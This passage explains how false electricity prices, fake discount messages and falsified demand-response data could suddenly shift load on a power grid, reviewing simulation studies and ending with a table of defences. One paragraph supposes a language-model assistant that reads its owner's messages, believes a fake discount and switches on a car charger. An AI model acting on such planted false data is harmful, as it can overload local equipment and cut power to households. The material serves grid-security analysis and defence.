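A false high price can switch off only the chargers that are running. In the early evening, that may be 0.7 GW, which the grid can absorb. On a night when 60% of all chargers are already running because the price really is low, it is 4.2 GW. A defender therefore needs to repeat the calculation for different hours, including those when real prices have already led many chargers to run at once.

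The 60% is the least certain number. It can't exceed the share of cars that are plugged in and have room in their batteries, and it also depends on how many chargers read the feed and how many of those act on it. An engineer can use the agreement test to measure what share of automatic chargers act on the feed. It is harder to measure what share of people do, though a London study of fake discounts tried to estimate it.

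If the same chargers' start times were spread over half an hour, perhaps by random delays, the load would grow by about 117 MW a minute. The operator would have time to bring in slower power stations, so the 1.5 GW of fast reserve would no longer be the limit.

### What follows a sudden imbalance

Most grid operators size their reserves to cover the loss of equipment. Under the N−1 criterion, a grid with N components must keep working after losing any one of them, such as its largest power station. According to *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019), North American operators face heavy fines if they break this rule. The criterion also offers some protection against a jump in demand, because a grid that can withstand the loss of 1.5 GW of generation can usually supply 1.5 GW of extra demand. A larger jump exceeds what the operator has planned for.

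**Inertia** acts first. Conventional power stations have heavy rotors that turn in step with the grid's frequency. When demand jumps, the rotors supply the missing power from their own motion and slow down, so the frequency falls. The initial rate of fall is

f₀ × ΔP / (2E)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the missing power and E is the energy stored in the rotors.

Suppose the invented grid runs at 50 Hz and its rotors store 175 gigawatt-seconds of energy. The jump of 3.5 GW makes the frequency fall by 0.5 Hz a second, so without any other response it would reach 49 Hz in two seconds. The stored energy could supply 3.5 GW for 50 seconds only if the rotors could slow to a standstill, and the grid stops working long before then.

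**Frequency reserves** take over within seconds. Controllers at power stations detect the falling frequency and raise output, and some batteries and large customers also respond. In Sweden, the quickest reserve responds in about one second and others within several seconds, according to *The Dark Side of Flexibility* (Myrén, Afzal and Asplund, 2025). These fast reserves stop the fall, and slower ones, which respond within 5 or 15 minutes, help bring the frequency back to normal.

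Suppose the invented grid's reserve builds up steadily and reaches its full 1.5 GW after five seconds. If demand had jumped by only 1.5 GW, the frequency would stop falling at about 49.5 Hz. With half the inertia and the same reserve, it would fall to about 48.9 Hz. Comparing the jump with the reserve is therefore only a first check, because the reserve also has to arrive in time. *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) points out that inertia tends to fall as renewable sources replace conventional generators, so a grid that can absorb a given jump on one day might not absorb it on another.

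**Automatic load shedding** begins if the frequency keeps falling. Relays disconnect preselected blocks of customers, excluding hospitals and other critical users, to reduce demand to match supply. On the invented grid, the first set of relays acts at 49 Hz and a second at 48.8 Hz, and each set disconnects 5% of demand. Demand was 30 GW before the signal and is now 33.5 GW.

The 3.5 GW jump takes the frequency below 49 Hz after a little over two seconds, and the relays disconnect about 1.7 GW of demand. That and the full reserve add up to 3.2 GW, 0.3 GW too little. The frequency keeps falling until the second block disconnects another 1.7 GW, and then it recovers. The grid has avoided a blackout, but a tenth of its demand has lost power, and most of that demand has nothing to do with car chargers.

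If shedding doesn't stop the fall, power stations disconnect to protect their machinery. Each disconnection removes more supply, so the frequency falls faster and more stations disconnect. This can black out the whole system. Operators then have to restart the grid in sections, a process called a black start, which Huang and colleagues say can take several days.

A sudden drop in demand raises the frequency, and disconnecting customers would raise it further. Power stations have to reduce their output, and some disconnect if the frequency goes too high.

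### Lines and transformers can overload while the frequency is normal

The whole grid shares roughly one frequency, but each line and transformer has its own limit. Suppose the transformer on the street of 100 homes can carry 400 kW, and the homes use 150 kW for everything except charging. Ten chargers running at once bring the load to 220 kW, while 60 bring it to 570 kW, which is 170 kW over the transformer's limit.

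The extra 350 kW from that street is one ten-thousandth of the 3.5 GW jump, so it has no noticeable effect on grid frequency. More reserve at the power stations wouldn't help, because the extra power would still have to pass through the same transformer. A utility therefore needs a separate estimate for each vulnerable part of its network. The coincidence factor on one street can be well above the average if, for example, a developer fitted every house with the same charger.

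An overload also unfolds differently from a fall in frequency. Wires and transformers take time to heat up, and their protective relays usually allow for this. Huang and colleagues used a standard formula for the time T, in seconds, before a relay disconnects a line:

T = 0.14 × Tₚ / ((I / Iₜₕ)^0.02 − 1)

I is the current, Iₜₕ is the current above which the relay starts to act, and Tₚ is a setting that controls how quickly it acts. They set the threshold at twice the line's normal limit and Tₚ at 0.05. A line carrying 2.2 times its limit then disconnects after 3.7 seconds, and one carrying three times its limit after 0.9 seconds.

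The consequences of an overload depend on where the equipment is. Losing a street's transformer cuts off the street, and the utility can usually restore supply fairly quickly. When a high-voltage transmission line disconnects, its power immediately shifts to other lines, in proportions set by the physics of the network. Those lines may overload and disconnect in turn. Such a cascade can cause a large blackout even if the grid had enough generation at the start.

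### The dispute over botnets of high-wattage devices

The most detailed work on sudden changes in demand concerns botnets, which are large groups of hacked devices under one party's control. A sudden change in demand from heaters or air conditioners affects the grid in the same way whether the agents running them are compromised or are sound but reading a false feed, so the botnet studies are useful evidence of how much the grid can absorb.

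Soltan and colleagues simulated sudden increases in demand on a small grid model that engineers often use for tests. It has nine nodes (junctions where lines, generators or customers connect), three generators and 315 MW of demand. A 30% increase, which would take an attacker about 90,000 air conditioners, lowered the frequency so much that every generator disconnected and the simulated grid shut down in less than ten seconds. An increase of roughly 20% could also push the frequency below the safe limit when inertia was low, but not when it was high.

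A separate analysis of line failures used a much larger model of the Polish grid. With data from summer 2008, a 1% increase in demand set off a cascade that disconnected 263 lines and cut off 86% of demand. With data from summer 2004, the same increase disconnected one line and caused no outage. More of the lines were already heavily loaded in the 2008 data.

Huang and colleagues accepted that such a botnet could harm a grid but thought these results overstated the danger. They began with the same nine-node model and a 15% rise in demand. When they left out load shedding, all the generators disconnected, a worse result than Soltan and colleagues had found. When they included it, relays disconnected 5% of demand when the frequency fell from its normal 60 Hz to 59.3 Hz, and a total of 15% by 58.9 Hz. The frequency then recovered, every generator stayed connected and no line remained overloaded.

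That comparison isolates the most important assumption, because only the load shedding changed. Several other assumptions also differed between the two studies.

| | Soltan and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic load shedding | Not fully included | Included, up to 25% of demand |
| Largest grid in the frequency tests | 9 nodes | More than 5,000 nodes |
| Overloaded lines | Disconnect as soon as they exceed their limit | Disconnect after a delay, and only above a higher threshold |
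| Frequency and line failures | Simulated separately, on different grids | Simulated together, on the same grid |
| Able to survive the loss of any one component | Disputed for the Polish model | Assumed |

Soltan and colleagues acknowledged the first difference, writing that they had not fully considered existing controls such as preventive load shedding and that their analysis of cascades might reflect only the worst case.

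The last row of the table concerns the 1% result. Huang and colleagues argued that a grid able to lose its largest power station should easily withstand a 1% rise in demand, so the Polish model probably did not meet the N−1 criterion. Soltan and colleagues had already pointed out that extra demand all over a grid sends power along different lines from those affected by the loss of one generator, so passing one test doesn't guarantee passing the other. Huang and colleagues agreed that the flows differ, but replied that a 1% rise spread over the whole grid would add only about 1% to the flow on most lines, and few lines are that close to disconnecting. Their argument seems the stronger one when the increase is small and evenly spread, but it applies less to increases that are large or concentrated in one area.

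Huang and colleagues then tested a model of a real North American grid, which they kept anonymous at its operator's request.

| Sudden change in demand | Result |
|---|---|
| 1% rise | Frequency settled at about 59.9 Hz, and no protection acted |
| 10% rise | Relays disconnected 5% of demand, and no further lines overloaded |
| 30% rise | Relays disconnected up to 25% of demand, and parts of the grid drifted to different frequencies |
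| 30% fall | Generators supplying 25% of the power disconnected, and the frequency returned close to 60 Hz |

None of these changes caused a system-wide blackout. A 10% rise would have required more than eight million air conditioners, and a 30% rise about 24 million.

In the 30% case, the grid avoided a blackout only by cutting off customers who made up as much as a quarter of all demand. The regions running at different frequencies could also have separated into islands, which are more vulnerable to the next fault. The frequencies had stopped moving apart by the end of the simulation but had not come back together.

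Huang and colleagues also assumed that every protective device worked as intended, though they note that some past blackouts happened because operators believed their grids met the N−1 criterion when a device was wrongly configured. They spread the change in demand evenly over the grid and left concentrated changes for later work. Their relay threshold of twice a line's limit is fairly lenient, so stricter settings might have caused more line failures. *MaDIoT 2.0* (2022) challenged their conclusion, arguing that an attacker with more knowledge of the grid could launch more sophisticated attacks.

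Together, the two studies suggest that load shedding is more likely than a total blackout when demand on a well-run grid rises suddenly and evenly by around 10%. The invented grid's jump of 3.5 GW, about 12% of its demand, also led to load shedding rather than a total blackout. Neither study examined neighbourhood transformers, so the results don't rule out local failures at much smaller increases.

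Both studies also assumed that the attacker controlled every device directly and could switch them all at once. A false price would probably have a weaker effect on the same number of devices, since some would ignore it and others would respond late. Even hacked devices may not be perfectly synchronized. Soltan and colleagues note that some air conditioners take 10 to 15 seconds to reach full power, by which time the fast reserves would already have responded.

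### Flexible resources compared with frequency reserves

An aggregator can move a large load without anyone hacking each device, because customers have already given it control of their devices. Myrén and colleagues asked whether Sweden's batteries, heat pumps, chargers and other flexible resources could together overwhelm the country's frequency reserves. They considered attacks that take control of these resources, usually through an aggregator, but not attacks that use false prices.

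They used the nine-node model again, scaled to Swedish conditions, and checked it against three real disturbances. In 2011, a nuclear plant disconnected, removing 1,400 MW. The frequency fell from about 50 Hz to 49.36 Hz in around ten seconds, and reserves brought it back to 49.8 Hz within 25 seconds. In April 2023, a fault removed 2,130 MW, well above the 1,450 MW that the grid was designed to lose. The frequency fell to 49.3 Hz before reserves and emergency imports stabilized it. Automatic load shedding was available but not needed.

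The model reproduced the lowest frequencies fairly well. For a loss as large as the one in 2023, it gave a minimum of 49.17 Hz, and the real grid had started from a slightly higher frequency. The model's timing is unreliable, because its simulated frequency recovered in about 12 seconds while the real grid took around 30.

Myrén and colleagues found that the change in frequency was roughly proportional to the change in load. They concluded that Sweden's flexible capacity in 2025 could be enough to disrupt the grid nationally, though an attacker would need to control a very large share of that capacity. Disrupting the grid would become easier as flexible capacity grew, and officials estimated that this capacity would more than quadruple by 2030.

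"Disrupt" is a weaker claim than "black out" and here mainly means pushing the frequency below 49.5 Hz, where operators may have to start disconnecting customers. The three real disturbances also pushed the frequency below that level, and the grid survived them all. In another calculation, Myrén and colleagues assumed that all the country's large batteries acted together to raise the frequency. After they subtracted the available reserves from the change in load, the frequency stayed within its normal range. That result depends on the optimistic assumption that every reserve responds in full and without delay.

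The nine-node model also can't show where lines would overload. Myrén and colleagues left line limits, protective relays and a fuller model of the reserves for later work. Huang and colleagues had criticized earlier research for leaving out relays. Because this study also leaves them out, it is better evidence about the initial fall or rise in frequency than about what happens next.

Grid operators increasingly use flexible resources to keep the frequency stable, so some of the equipment whose load a false signal could move may also be part of the reserve meant to absorb that change. If chargers that pause on request provided 0.5 GW of the invented grid's reserve, and the false signal overrode those requests, only 1 GW would remain. The shortfall after the 3.5 GW jump would be 2.5 GW instead of 2 GW. A defender should check which devices supply the reserve under each contract before counting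 that reserve as protection.

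## What studies of false prices and demand-response messages found

The estimate for the invented grid assumed that a false price would get 60% of a million chargers running. Several research groups have tried to calculate such a response instead of assuming it. Their results range from about 2% of demand going unserved to a blackout of an entire city, and much of the difference comes from what each group put into its model. All the results come from simulations, some of which use real load data or a survey, and no group sent a false signal to real customers.

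### Five questions to ask of a study

- Who or what acts on the false value? It could be a person reading a text message, a controller in a charger, a forecasting model, or the utility's own pricing program. A result about people may not hold for chargers.
- What share of users does it reach? Researchers often choose this number themselves. The share of flexible load also matters more than the share of customers, because one factory can outweigh a thousand homes.
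- What does the attacker know? An attacker who knows exactly how customers will respond can do more harm than one who has to guess.
- Does the attacker want money or instability? Someone who hopes to pay less for electricity needs the grid to keep working.
- Which of the grid's protections does the model include? In the dispute over botnets, adding load shedding was enough to save the nine-node grid.

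*Profiting from attacks on real-time price communications in smart grids* argues that someone who strategically disrupts price messages could profit from the resulting instability.

### How prices and demand drive each other

Under real-time pricing, a grid operator announces a price for each period, perhaps half an hour, before it knows how much electricity customers will use at that price. It has to rely on their earlier usage, so each price affects demand, which then affects the next price.

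Suppose supply and demand balance at $20 a megawatt-hour. For each dollar above that, power stations offer 100 MW more and customers use 150 MW less. The operator's simplest method is to set the price at which power stations would supply exactly what customers used in the last period. If the price starts at $21, customers use 150 MW less than at balance, so the operator lowers the price to $18.50. Customers then use 225 MW more than at balance, so the next price is $22.25, and the one after that is about $16.60. Each swing is one and a half times as large as the one before, even though no one has falsified a price.

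Tan, Badrinath Krishna and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of Integrity Attacks on Real-Time Pricing in Smart Grids*, wanted to study false prices in a system that was stable without them, so they gave the operator a more careful rule:

new price = old price − 2g × surplus / (a + b)

The surplus is scheduled supply minus demand. The slopes a and b are how much supply and demand change per dollar, here 100 MW and 150 MW. The gain g, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the operator reacts. At $21 the surplus is 250 MW, so with g = 0.5 the operator cuts the price by $1 to $20 in one step.

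This rule multiplies the price's distance from balance by 1 − 2g in each period. With g = 0.2, the factor is 0.6 and the price approaches $20 gradually. With g = 0.8, the factor is −0.6, so the price overshoots $20 by a smaller amount each period. If everyone receives the true price, any g between 0 and 1 brings the price to $20.

### Old prices

In what Tan and colleagues call a delay attack, some customers receive genuine prices that are out of date, for example because their meters' clocks are wrong. Let r be the share of flexible demand that responds to these old prices, L the number of periods by which they are late, and h the ratio b/a, which is 1.5 in the example. If xₜ is the price's distance from balance in period t, the rule now gives

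xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 2g × [(1 + (1 − r)h)xₜ + rh·xₜ₋ₗ] / (1 + h)

The small l in the last subscript stands for the delay L. Customers with current prices help correct the latest error, while customers with delayed prices respond to an earlier error that may since have changed direction.

Tan and colleagues proved that the system remains stable for any delay if r is no more than one half. One passage in their paper suggests that an r of exactly one half could be enough to destabilize prices, but the proof shows that the system is stable at that value, so the attacker needs r to be greater than one half. *Errata*, a 2014 correction notice, fixes a sign in this part of the paper and reports that the results are unaffected.

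A short calculation shows where the half comes from. The next error is a combination of the current error and an old one, and errors die out if the sizes of the two multipliers add up to less than 1. With a small gain, the sum is

1 − 2g × (1 + h − 2rh) / (1 + h)

which is below 1 if r is less than ½ + 1/(2h). With a larger gain, the multiplier of the current error can turn negative. The sum is then 2g − 1, which is always below 1. However sensitive demand is to price, the limit on r never falls to one half. In the example, h is 1.5 and the limit is about 83%, so old prices couldn't destabilize the system if they reached only 70% of flexible demand.

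Reaching more than half of customers is therefore necessary but not always sufficient to stop the price from settling, because the outcome also depends on the gain, the delay and customers' sensitivity to price. In one of Tan and colleagues' examples, all customers received old prices and g was 0.2. The price settled with a delay of 11 half-hour periods, but not with a delay of 12.

The condition also applies to the share of flexible demand, not the share of customers. Tan and colleagues treated the two as equal, which was very nearly true in their numerical tests but would be a poor assumption on a network where a few large customers had most of the flexible load. A defender there should measure flexible load in megawatts rather than count meters, and also check whether the meters all get the time from the same server. Tan and colleagues note that an attacker could use such a server to reach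 more than half of them at once.

### Prices that are too high or too low

A scaling attack multiplies the price customers see by a constant. Tan and colleagues found that the system remains stable if the false prices are higher than the true ones. False prices that are lower can destabilize it because customers respond more strongly to each change.

Their demand model has a price elasticity of −0.8, so a 1% fall in price raises flexible demand by about 0.8%. If customers see half the true price, their flexible demand is 0.5⁻⁰·⁸, or about 1.74, times what it would have been. It also changes 1.74 times as much whenever the true price moves. The operator tuned the rule to the usual response, so it now overcorrects.

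If k is the factor that multiplies the price, the system is certain to be stable, whatever the value of h, when

g < 1 / (1 + r(k⁻⁰·⁸ − 1))

When all customers see half the true price, the limit on the gain g is about 0.57. A gain of 0.5 is still safe, but 0.8 may not be. A lower gain tolerates more false data but makes the price follow real changes in demand more slowly.

A single falsely high price could still do harm by switching off many devices at once, like the 4.2 GW of chargers on the invented grid. Stability here means only that errors shrink from one period to the next. Tan and colleagues' model can't show the mass switch-off because it assumes that generation always meets demand, and so leaves out frequency, inertia and reserves.

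They did test the effect on local equipment, using a simulated urban network with 1,405 houses and demand patterns from New South Wales, Australia. When all the houses received prices that were four and a half hours late, demand swung more and more widely, and some equipment exceeded its rating by up to 350%. In practice, circuit breakers would have opened well before that. When 65% of the houses received prices that were 12 hours late, the swings died down at first without overloading anything. On the 12th day, as the underlying demand changed, the swings returned and caused many overloads, which a week-long test would have missed. With less than half the houses affected, the system remained stable, as the theory predicts.

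The simulated operator used the same rule throughout and never detected anything unusual. The houses' flexible demand depended only on the latest price they had received, whereas a real charger stops when the battery is full, however low the price. Both assumptions make long-lasting swings more likely.

Giraldo, Cárdenas and Quijano (2014) considered a more powerful attacker in *Attenuating the Impact of Integrity Attacks on Real-Time Pricing in Smart Grids*. Their *Integrity Attacks on Real-Time Pricing in Smart Grids* allowed any false price signal, not just scaled or delayed ones. The guarantee for half of demand applies only to delays, so it isn't a general safety limit.

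### A fake discount in London

In *How weaponizing disinformation can bring down a city’s power grid*, Raman, AlShebli and colleagues (2020) studied an attack that targets people instead of devices. In their scenario, an attacker sends residents a message offering a false discount on electricity during the evening peak, when the grid is already busiest. Some residents believe it and move their electricity use, including car charging, into those hours.

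The layout of London's distribution network is not public, so Raman and colleagues built a substitute from a street map. They assumed that power lines follow roads, connected every building to one of nine real substations, and treated each building as a household. A line disconnected if its load exceeded its usual peak by more than 10%, and so did every line further from the substation.

The researchers assumed that the utility had already upgraded the lines to handle normal charging for whatever share of households owned electric cars. More cars therefore gave residents more load to move, but also meant larger lines. The grid became more vulnerable as ownership rose to 20% and less vulnerable beyond that.

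When 20% of households had electric cars and 17% of residents followed the message, the size of the blackout depended heavily on the lines' spare capacity.

| Capacity above the usual peak | Residents without power |
|---|---|
| 10% | 35.4% |
| 15% | 5.9% |
| 20% | 1.4% |

An invented line helps to explain the steep fall. It serves 100 homes with a combined peak of 200 kW, and 20 of the homes have a 7 kW car charger. If 17% of homes follow the message, an average of 3.4 chargers start, adding about 24 kW, or 12% of the peak. That is above a 10% margin but below a 15% one. Chance matters too, because more car owners will believe the message on some streets than on others. Three extra chargers are enough to exceed the 10% margin, five to exceed 15%, and six to exceed 20%. If each of the 20 car owners independently has a 17% chance of following the message, the chances of this are about 69%,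 24% and 11%. (The example ignores other appliances and assumes that none of these cars would have been charging anyway.)

The timing of grid upgrades mattered even more. If London in 2025 still had the grid of 2020, a follow-through rate of 5% could black out the whole city. If the utility had already built the grid needed for 2030, fewer than 20% of residents would lose power even if everyone followed the message. These are the model's projections for 2025 and don't describe London's actual grid that year.

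### How many people would follow the message

To estimate follow-through, Raman and colleagues surveyed 5,124 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant saw a message offering 50% off electricity from 8 p.m. to 10 p.m. The message appeared to come from either a stranger or a friend, and some versions required clicking a link. Participants rated how likely they were to change their electricity use and to forward the message, mostly on a scale from 0 to 10.

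People often overstate what they would do, so the researchers converted the answers into probabilities in three ways. An answer of 5 became 50%, 50% squared (25%), or 50% cubed (12.5%). The true relationship between people's answers and their behavior is unknown.

They then simulated how the message spread through four kinds of artificial social network, each with one million people. Each simulated person copied the answers of a random participant. They used two models of influence. In one, each copy of the message has a separate chance of persuading its recipient. In the other, a person acts after receiving the message from a certain number of friends. People who forwarded the message sent it to up to three friends. The simulation stopped after one round of forwarding because earlier research had found that most online messages spread no further.

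The attacker initially reached 10%, 20% or 30% of the population. Across the combinations, between 3.2% and 26.8% of people followed the message. These are shares of the whole population, including people who never received it, so they correspond to r × f in the van example rather than to f alone. Messages without a link always did better, which is worrying because advice about phishing usually focuses on links.

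Raman and colleagues combined the two halves of the study for a city where 15% of households had electric cars. If the attacker initially reached 30% of people, 9.4% to 26.8% of the population followed the message, and between 5.6% and 100% of residents lost power. A less than threefold increase in the share of people who followed the message therefore turned a limited outage into a complete one. A defender can't tell which values in this range are likely without knowing how well the survey answers predict behaviour.

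The complete blackout also depends on a heavily loaded grid whose lines disconnect as soon as they exceed the 10% margin. Huang and colleagues used delayed relays with a much higher threshold for transmission lines, and similar settings in the London model would probably have kept more lines connected, at least for a while. Raman and colleagues left out load shedding and extra generation, arguing that more generation wouldn't help an overloaded line and that utilities would probably disconnect homes before hospitals or businesses. Their argument is reasonable, but deliberately disconnecting a few streets could still prevent the loss of a line that serves many more.

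### When software reads the message

Raman and colleagues state that their scenario doesn't apply to homes where an automated system schedules appliances using the utility's prices. Such a system would not normally read a text message about a discount. An attacker would have to get a false price into the feed the system reads, which is usually harder than sending messages from a disguised number.

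If a false price did reach the system, the chargers would respond without anyone having to follow through on an intention. The response rate could therefore be much higher than the survey suggests, and thousands of chargers could respond within seconds. The price wouldn't need to be forwarded, because the feed already reaches every charger.

The London percentages are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit for automated chargers. The limiting effect of spare line capacity is more likely to carry over, because whether a line overloads depends on the load, whatever caused it. An assistant built on a language model that both read its owner's messages and controlled the charger might believe a fake discount as a person would and act on it as quickly as a controller. Neither the survey nor the simulations tested such an assistant.

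### False forecasts and factory schedules

Factories can also save money by using electricity when it is cheap, but they often plan production a day ahead from forecast prices. In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer (2026) examined how much of this saving could be lost because of false data. Their result is more reassuring than the London study's, although they asked a different question.

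Kortmann and Cramer trained a neural network to predict German electricity prices from forecasts of demand, wind and solar power and from the previous day's prices. A second program used the predictions to schedule a factory's production at the lowest cost. The attacker slightly changed the network's inputs, and Kortmann and Cramer calculated what the resulting schedule would have cost at the true prices.

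They compared an attacker who tried to make the price forecast as wrong as possible with one who tried to turn the day's price pattern upside down, so that expensive hours looked cheap. The first attack produced forecast errors two to three times as large, but the second cost the factory more.

Suppose a factory has to run for two of the next four hours and uses 1 megawatt-hour in each.

| Forecast | Prices by hour (€) | Average error | Hours chosen | True cost |
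|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40, 45, 55, 60 | €0 | 1 and 2 | €85 |
| Every price €30 too low | 10, 15, 25, 30 | €30 | 1 and 2 | €85 |
| Pattern upside down | 60, 55, 45, 40 | €15 | 3 and 4 | €115 |

Lowering every forecast price by €30 does no harm, because the same hours are still the cheapest. The upside-down forecast has half the average error but leads the factory to run during the two most expensive hours. Spreading production evenly over the four hours would have cost €100, so the factory would have done better without a forecast.

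The algebra is short. If qₜ is the electricity used in hour t, Pₜ the price, and c the amount added to every price, the expected cost of a schedule is

Σ (Pₜ + c)qₜ = Σ Pₜqₜ + c Σ qₜ

The factory has to make a fixed amount each day, so in the simplest model Σ qₜ is the same for every schedule. The last term therefore adds the same amount to the cost of every schedule and doesn't change which one is cheapest. A false forecast changes the schedule only if it changes the hours' prices relative to each other, and even then the change may be too small to make a different schedule the cheapest.

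Kortmann and Cramer judged by eye how large changes to the input data could be before a person would notice them. When the changes stayed within that limit, factories kept about 90% of their savings from flexible production. A modeled factory that had been saving 8.3% of its electricity costs would still save about 7.5%.

They also tested models of four real industrial processes, all of which kept more than 90% of their savings. A plant that splits water to make hydrogen had the largest saving. It would have saved €896,000 in November 2024 without an attack, and the upside-down forecast reduced this by €40,900. Much larger changes, which a person could easily spot, raised the loss to €785,500 and would have made an aluminium plant pay more than if it had run at a constant rate.

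The attacker in this study knew every detail of the forecasting model, which is unlikely in practice, so real attacks might do less damage. But inverting the price pattern is a fairly crude strategy, and Kortmann and Cramer expect that a better-designed attack could cost factories more. The largest changes nearly eliminated the savings in winter but not in summer, because solar power gives summer prices a strong daily pattern.

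The 90% figure measures money, not grid stability. Suppose ten factories can each move 100 MW between two hours priced at €40 and €41 a megawatt-hour. A false forecast that moves them all to the second hour costs them €1,000 in total, too little for any of them to notice, but it shifts 1 GW of load. Kortmann and Cramer scheduled one factory at a time and didn't model the grid, so their study can't show whether such a shift would be likely or harmful. Flexible factories could keep nearly all their savings and still overload a line if they all relied on the same false forecast.

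### Attackers with a goal

The attackers modelled by Tan and colleagues follow a fixed pattern, such as sending old prices. Barreto, Cárdenas and colleagues, in *CPS* (2014), modelled two attackers who choose the false signal that best serves their purpose. One is a fraudster who wants cheaper electricity, and the other is a malicious attacker who wants to cause the largest possible sudden overload. Both have taken over the central system that calculates prices or commands, so they can reach every customer.

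In the model, the price rises with total consumption, so the fraudster can benefit by persuading other customers to use less, without tampering with a meter. Suppose 1,000 customers each use 1 kilowatt-hour at 20 cents, and the price is proportional to total use. If a false signal makes 300 of them halve their consumption, the total falls by 15% and so does the price, to 17 cents. Barreto and colleagues point out that the culprit is hard to identify because the fraudster's bill is correct and many innocent customers benefit too.

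A malicious attacker produces a sudden peak, while a fraudster has a strong incentive to keep changes small, so a defender who watches only for sudden overloads could miss years of fraud.

Barreto and colleagues compared dynamic pricing, in which customers respond to a price, with direct load control, in which a company switches their equipment on or off. They found dynamic pricing more resilient to both kinds of attacker, probably because customers can weigh a false price against their own needs, whereas a false command controls their equipment directly. This advantage could shrink if customers leave the decision to controllers that all respond to prices in the same way.

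Barreto and colleagues studied sudden peaks by simulating how customers gradually adjust their electricity use. Analyzing only the level where consumption settles would miss a brief overload before that. The simulated customers know what electricity is worth to them and keep improving their choices. Real households are less attentive, so the comparison between the two schemes is more useful than the predicted peak sizes.

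### Misleading the program that sets the payments

In some demand-response schemes, false customer data mislead the utility or aggregator that sets the payments. Its program records how much each customer reduced consumption at past payments, estimates how sensitive customers are to the payment, and uses those estimates to set the next one. *Causative Cyberattacks on Online Learning-based Automated Demand Response Systems* (Acharya, Dvorkin and Karri, 2021) examines what happens when an attacker falsifies the responses from which the program learns.

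The program in their study assumes that a customer's reduction follows a straight line:

reduction = β₁ × payment rate + β₀

After each event, the program adjusts β₁, the reduction it expects for each dollar per kilowatt-hour offered, and β₀, the reduction it expects at a rate of zero, to fit what the customer appeared to do. If β₀ is zero and β₁ is 500 kW for all customers combined, a reduction of 750 kW requires a rate of $1.50 per kilowatt-hour. If false responses lower the program's estimate of β₁ by 5%, to 475 kW, it will offer about $1.58 for the same reduction.

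Acharya and colleagues simulated an attacker trying to change β₁ by 5%. They took records of just over 20 events at a New York University building and divided the reductions among 50 artificial customers. The attacker needed about 30% of the customers, chosen for their influence on the estimates, and at least 65 events. The group still delivered the total reduction the aggregator had promised throughout, so checking only the total would not have revealed the attack. The attacker could have worked faster by letting the total differ from the promised amount, but would have been easier to detect.

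The result is evidence that a learning program can learn a small, persistent error. The number of customers needed is less certain, because the 50 customers were artificial and all based on one building's data. A scheme with fixed payments would avoid the problem because it doesn't learn, but an attacker could still falsify the time of an event.

Acharya and colleagues also simulated sending a false payment offer to customers on the university's microgrid to destabilize it. The microgrid is a small network with 13.4 MW of generation that can run separately from the city's grid. Multiplying the offer by 50 increased the customers' demand reduction by about 21.5%. The frequency rose to 1.8% above normal when the event began. When the event ended, demand returned all together without another false message, and the frequency fell to 1.9% below normal. Both deviations were well outside the limits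 of about 0.8% at which protective relays can act.

An offer 50 times the usual amount would be easy to recognize as wrong. The frequency result also comes from a very small grid, which the researchers modeled with a single equivalent generator. The same change of a few megawatts would hardly affect the frequency of a national grid.

### When neither side knows how customers will respond

Many earlier studies modeled attackers who could predict exactly how customers would react. Tang, Guerrero and Zio (2024) considered that unrealistic in *Securing demand–response in smart grids against false pricing attacks*. In their study, neither the attacker nor the grid operator knows how customers respond to prices, and neither has the resources to cover every smart meter.

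They modelled the contest as a Markov game, in which two players repeatedly choose actions that change the situation they both face next. The game is zero-sum, meaning the attacker gains whatever the operator loses. In each round, the attacker chooses which customers' prices to falsify and the operator chooses which to protect. Customers then adjust their consumption, and the operator uses their total consumption to calculate prices for the next round.

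Both players learned by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. The aim was to find a pair of strategies where neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. Tang and colleagues tested this on a standard 34-node model of a local network. At worst, the attack left 1.96% of demand unserved. Protecting some customers reduced unserved demand by 50% to 70%. If the same reduction applied to the worst case, between 0.6% and 1% of demand would go unserved.

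This result differs from the complete blackout in London partly because the two models treat overloads differently. In Tang and colleagues' model, the operator disconnects as little of the network as possible when demand is too high, while in the London model an overloaded line disconnects itself and everything beyond it. Real utilities probably fall between the two, since they can shed load but don't always choose the best place or act in time. The networks, attackers and customers also differ, so the difference in results can't be attributed to load shedding alone.

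### The studies compared

The table sets out what acts on the false data in each study, and how far its result reaches.

| Study | What acts on the false data | What it shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Price-responsive demand | Old prices must affect more than half of flexible demand to destabilize the modelled system; scaled prices must be too low | Effects on frequency, or safety from other kinds of false price |
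| Raman and colleagues | People reading a message | A fake discount could black out a heavily loaded city, depending strongly on spare line capacity | How people would really behave, or how automated devices would respond |
| Kortmann and Cramer | A price-forecasting model used by a factory | Hard-to-notice changes leave about 90% of the savings, and the pattern of errors matters more than their size | Whether many factories moving together would harm the grid |
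| Barreto and colleagues | Customers or equipment under a compromised central system | Dynamic pricing resists fraud and sabotage better than direct control in the models tested | Whether the advantage holds when identical controllers respond to prices |
| Acharya and colleagues | A program that learns customers' responses, and customers who receive a false offer | False responses can slowly raise payments; one extreme offer can disturb a microgrid | How many real customers an attacker would need, or any effect on a national grid |
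| Tang and colleagues | Customers whose smart meters receive false prices | Limited protection can more than halve the unserved demand on a small test network | Results for a large grid, or for an operator who sheds load badly |

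## Limiting, detecting and withdrawing a false signal

The operator in Tang and colleagues' simulation protected only some customers from false prices and still cut unserved demand by more than half. Each defence available for real devices likewise covers only part of the problem.

| Defence | What it stops | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, time-stamped messages | Altered and replayed values | False values from the real publisher | Key management, reliable clocks |
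| Independent cross-checks | A false value in a minority of sources | Several copies of one false source | Extra feeds, if they exist |
| Plausibility limits | Extreme values | False values in the normal range | Lost response to genuine extremes |
| Caps on each response | Large, fast changes by one device | Growth in the number of devices | Slower charging |
| Random start delays | Simultaneous starts | The eventual total | Late response to true signals |
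| Varied decision rules | Unanimous response to ordinary values | Extreme values, a shared recent history | A less predictable response |
| Local measurements | Responses that strain the grid nearby | Strain the device can't measure | Uneven treatment of customers |

Signatures, cross-checks and plausibility limits help keep a false value out of an agent's decision. Caps, delays, varied rules and local measurements reduce the damage if one gets in. They also reduce the damage when a signal is true but too many agents follow it.

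### Signed and time-stamped messages

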